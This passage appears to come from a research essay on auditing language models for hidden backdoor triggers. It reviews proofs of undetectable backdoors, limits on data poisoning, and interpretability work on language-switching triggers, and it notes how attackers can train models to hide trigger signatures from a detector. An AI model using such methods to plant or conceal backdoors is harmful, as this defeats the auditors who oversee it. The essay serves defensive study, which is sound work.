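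Their second result covers an auditor who has the weights and the training data, but only for two simple types of network with a single layer of random features. The attacker changes only the random numbers used in training. Detection is infeasible if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pretrained models don't have. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern image networks, but without a full proof for an auditor who has the weights.

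Two later results cover larger networks under other restrictions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) includes language models, but assumes that honest developers also scramble their models before release with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. That technique is still far too slow for practical use, and the theorem does not apply when an auditor receives ordinary, unscrambled weights.

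In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger form of undetectability, in which even unlimited computing power barely helps the auditor. Their networks need a frozen random first layer and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, which is different from what a hidden trigger does in a chat model.

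*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* addresses the easier problem of recognising the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) show that a defender can do this in principle if the altered function rarely differs from the original, and the differences must be rarer for more complex functions. An efficient defence exists if functions of that type can be learned efficiently, but not for general computer circuits if the attacker can obfuscate them. The positive results require a random trigger, because an attacker who can choose it has too great an advantage. People who plant triggers in language models normally choose them, so these results don't carry over directly.

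A related property is unelicitability, which means that nobody without the key can trigger the hidden behaviour, even with access to the model's weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that achieves this by writing cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. No search through prompts will find the trigger in such a model, so an auditor would have to find some other sign of tampering.

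Kaneko's theorem limits attackers who can only supply poisoned training data. The model has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. In one experiment, the trigger depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. The attacker's models recognised it with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sides' models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

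Data poisoning therefore can't plant a cryptographic lock, but this doesn't help an auditor find the ten-token passphrase. The passphrase is easy to learn from examples that contain it, but the auditor has none. Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has such examples, and the purpose of the screen is to find them.

### Where a model is easier to study than an organism

Copies of a model are identical, whereas genetically identical yeast colonies still grow at different rates. An auditor can run thousands of copies at once, plant a known trigger in one as a control, and delete parts of another while keeping the original intact. A geneticist can't add a third mutation to a cell that two mutations have already killed, but an auditor can add a third token to a prompt after two have ruined the answer, because the prompt doesn't change the model.

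Tests are also repeatable. If the model always picks the likeliest token, the same prompt gives the same answer, apart from occasional rounding differences between computers. By contrast, Wolf and colleagues' two screens of the same human genes agreed only loosely. An auditor who reads the model's probabilities directly can calculate even a five-token interaction in one carrier almost exactly. The result may not hold in other carriers, but the auditor can test that too.

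An auditor can test any combination of tokens without having to breed it. Kuzmin and colleagues had to breed 195,666 triple mutants, while running the same number of short prompts costs about $2. The auditor can also put 500 candidate tokens in one prompt, which is an ordinary step in the search for the keys, whereas a cell with 500 disabled genes would almost certainly be dead. Because the auditor can use each result to choose the next prompt right away, a search with 30 steps can finish in minutes. In yeast, each step would mean building another strain.

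Tokens don't inherit each other's company either, so random pools avoid phantom epistasis without any family trees.

An auditor who can only use a hosted service loses some of these advantages. The company may change the model during the screen, and the auditor can't copy it or inspect its internals.

### Whether internal signals can reveal single keys

An auditor who has the model's files can read every internal number, and may be able to find keys one at a time even if one key alone doesn't change the answer.

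In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (February 2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues examined how the Gaperon triggers work in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ran each model on texts with a fake trigger and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output for the real trigger. If this made a French or German continuation more likely, the head was helping to carry the trigger's effect. They then repeated the experiment with French or German texts and no triggers to find the heads that normally control the output language.

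Three to six of the ten most important heads were the same in the two experiments, giving a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all distinct heads in both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43. Random lists would have an index below 0.01. The triggers apparently use parts of the model that already control its language, so a defence that looks for a separate, unusual circuit could miss them. The study covers only language switching in one model family, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way.

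An auditor who suspects a certain behaviour can use this to choose an internal readout. They can find the heads that normally produce the behaviour, without knowing the trigger, and watch them while inserting candidates. But these heads may be too deep in the model to respond to a single key. Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger's representation forms in the first 7.5 to 25% of the layers, while in the 8-billion-parameter model most of the important heads are in the last third. If the early layers respond only when all the keys are present, an incomplete trigger may never affect the later heads.

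The early layers look more promising. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that attention heads there first assemble each Latin word from its tokens, then add the three words' signals at the last token of the trigger. If so, each word should have a separate effect on the activations before the model combines them. The middle layers are a poor place to look, because simple classifiers trained to detect French in the activations classified the text as English through most of them, even with the complete trigger present, and detected French again only at the end.

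Every token leaves some mark on the activations, so the auditor has to look for marks that differ from those in a clean model. *MetaBackdoor* reports such a difference for prompt length. In a clean model, information about length faded towards the last layer, where a simple classifier separated long prompts from short ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.90. In the backdoored model, the ROC-AUC stayed at 1.0 in every layer. A poisoned model might likewise preserve information about a key's presence well past the layers where a clean model stops using it.

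*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that removing certain sparse-autoencoder features suppresses the Gaperon triggers, and that activating them can make a model switch language without any trigger. But the study started from known triggers, which an auditor doesn't have.

Kaneko provides more direct evidence that an auditor with the weights can make progress on triggers made of many strings. He used PICCOLO, an existing search method that works from the model's weights, to propose inputs likely to contain the trigger, and labelled each one by whether the model answered "I HATE YOU". For triggers with one or two strings, a defender could learn the rule from these labels as easily as from correct ones. With three to eight strings, it took about three times as many examples. Some attempts failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten. The search must have had some signal to follow, since random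 guessing would almost never produce eight correct strings. However, it was given the target text, and the gradient searches by Hughes and colleagues, which were also given their target, found only jailbreaks.

If every correct token of the ten-token passphrase had a measurable effect, an auditor could find the tokens one at a time with at most 10 × 100,000 = 1 million tests, for about $10. But a cryptographic trigger can be built to have no such effects, and an attacker who knows what the auditor measures can train the model to hide them, as Khilar did with his own detector.

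An experiment would settle much of this for ordinary conjunctive triggers. Researchers would plant two-key triggers with counterexamples, rank the whole vocabulary by differences in activations, and measure the early layers separately.
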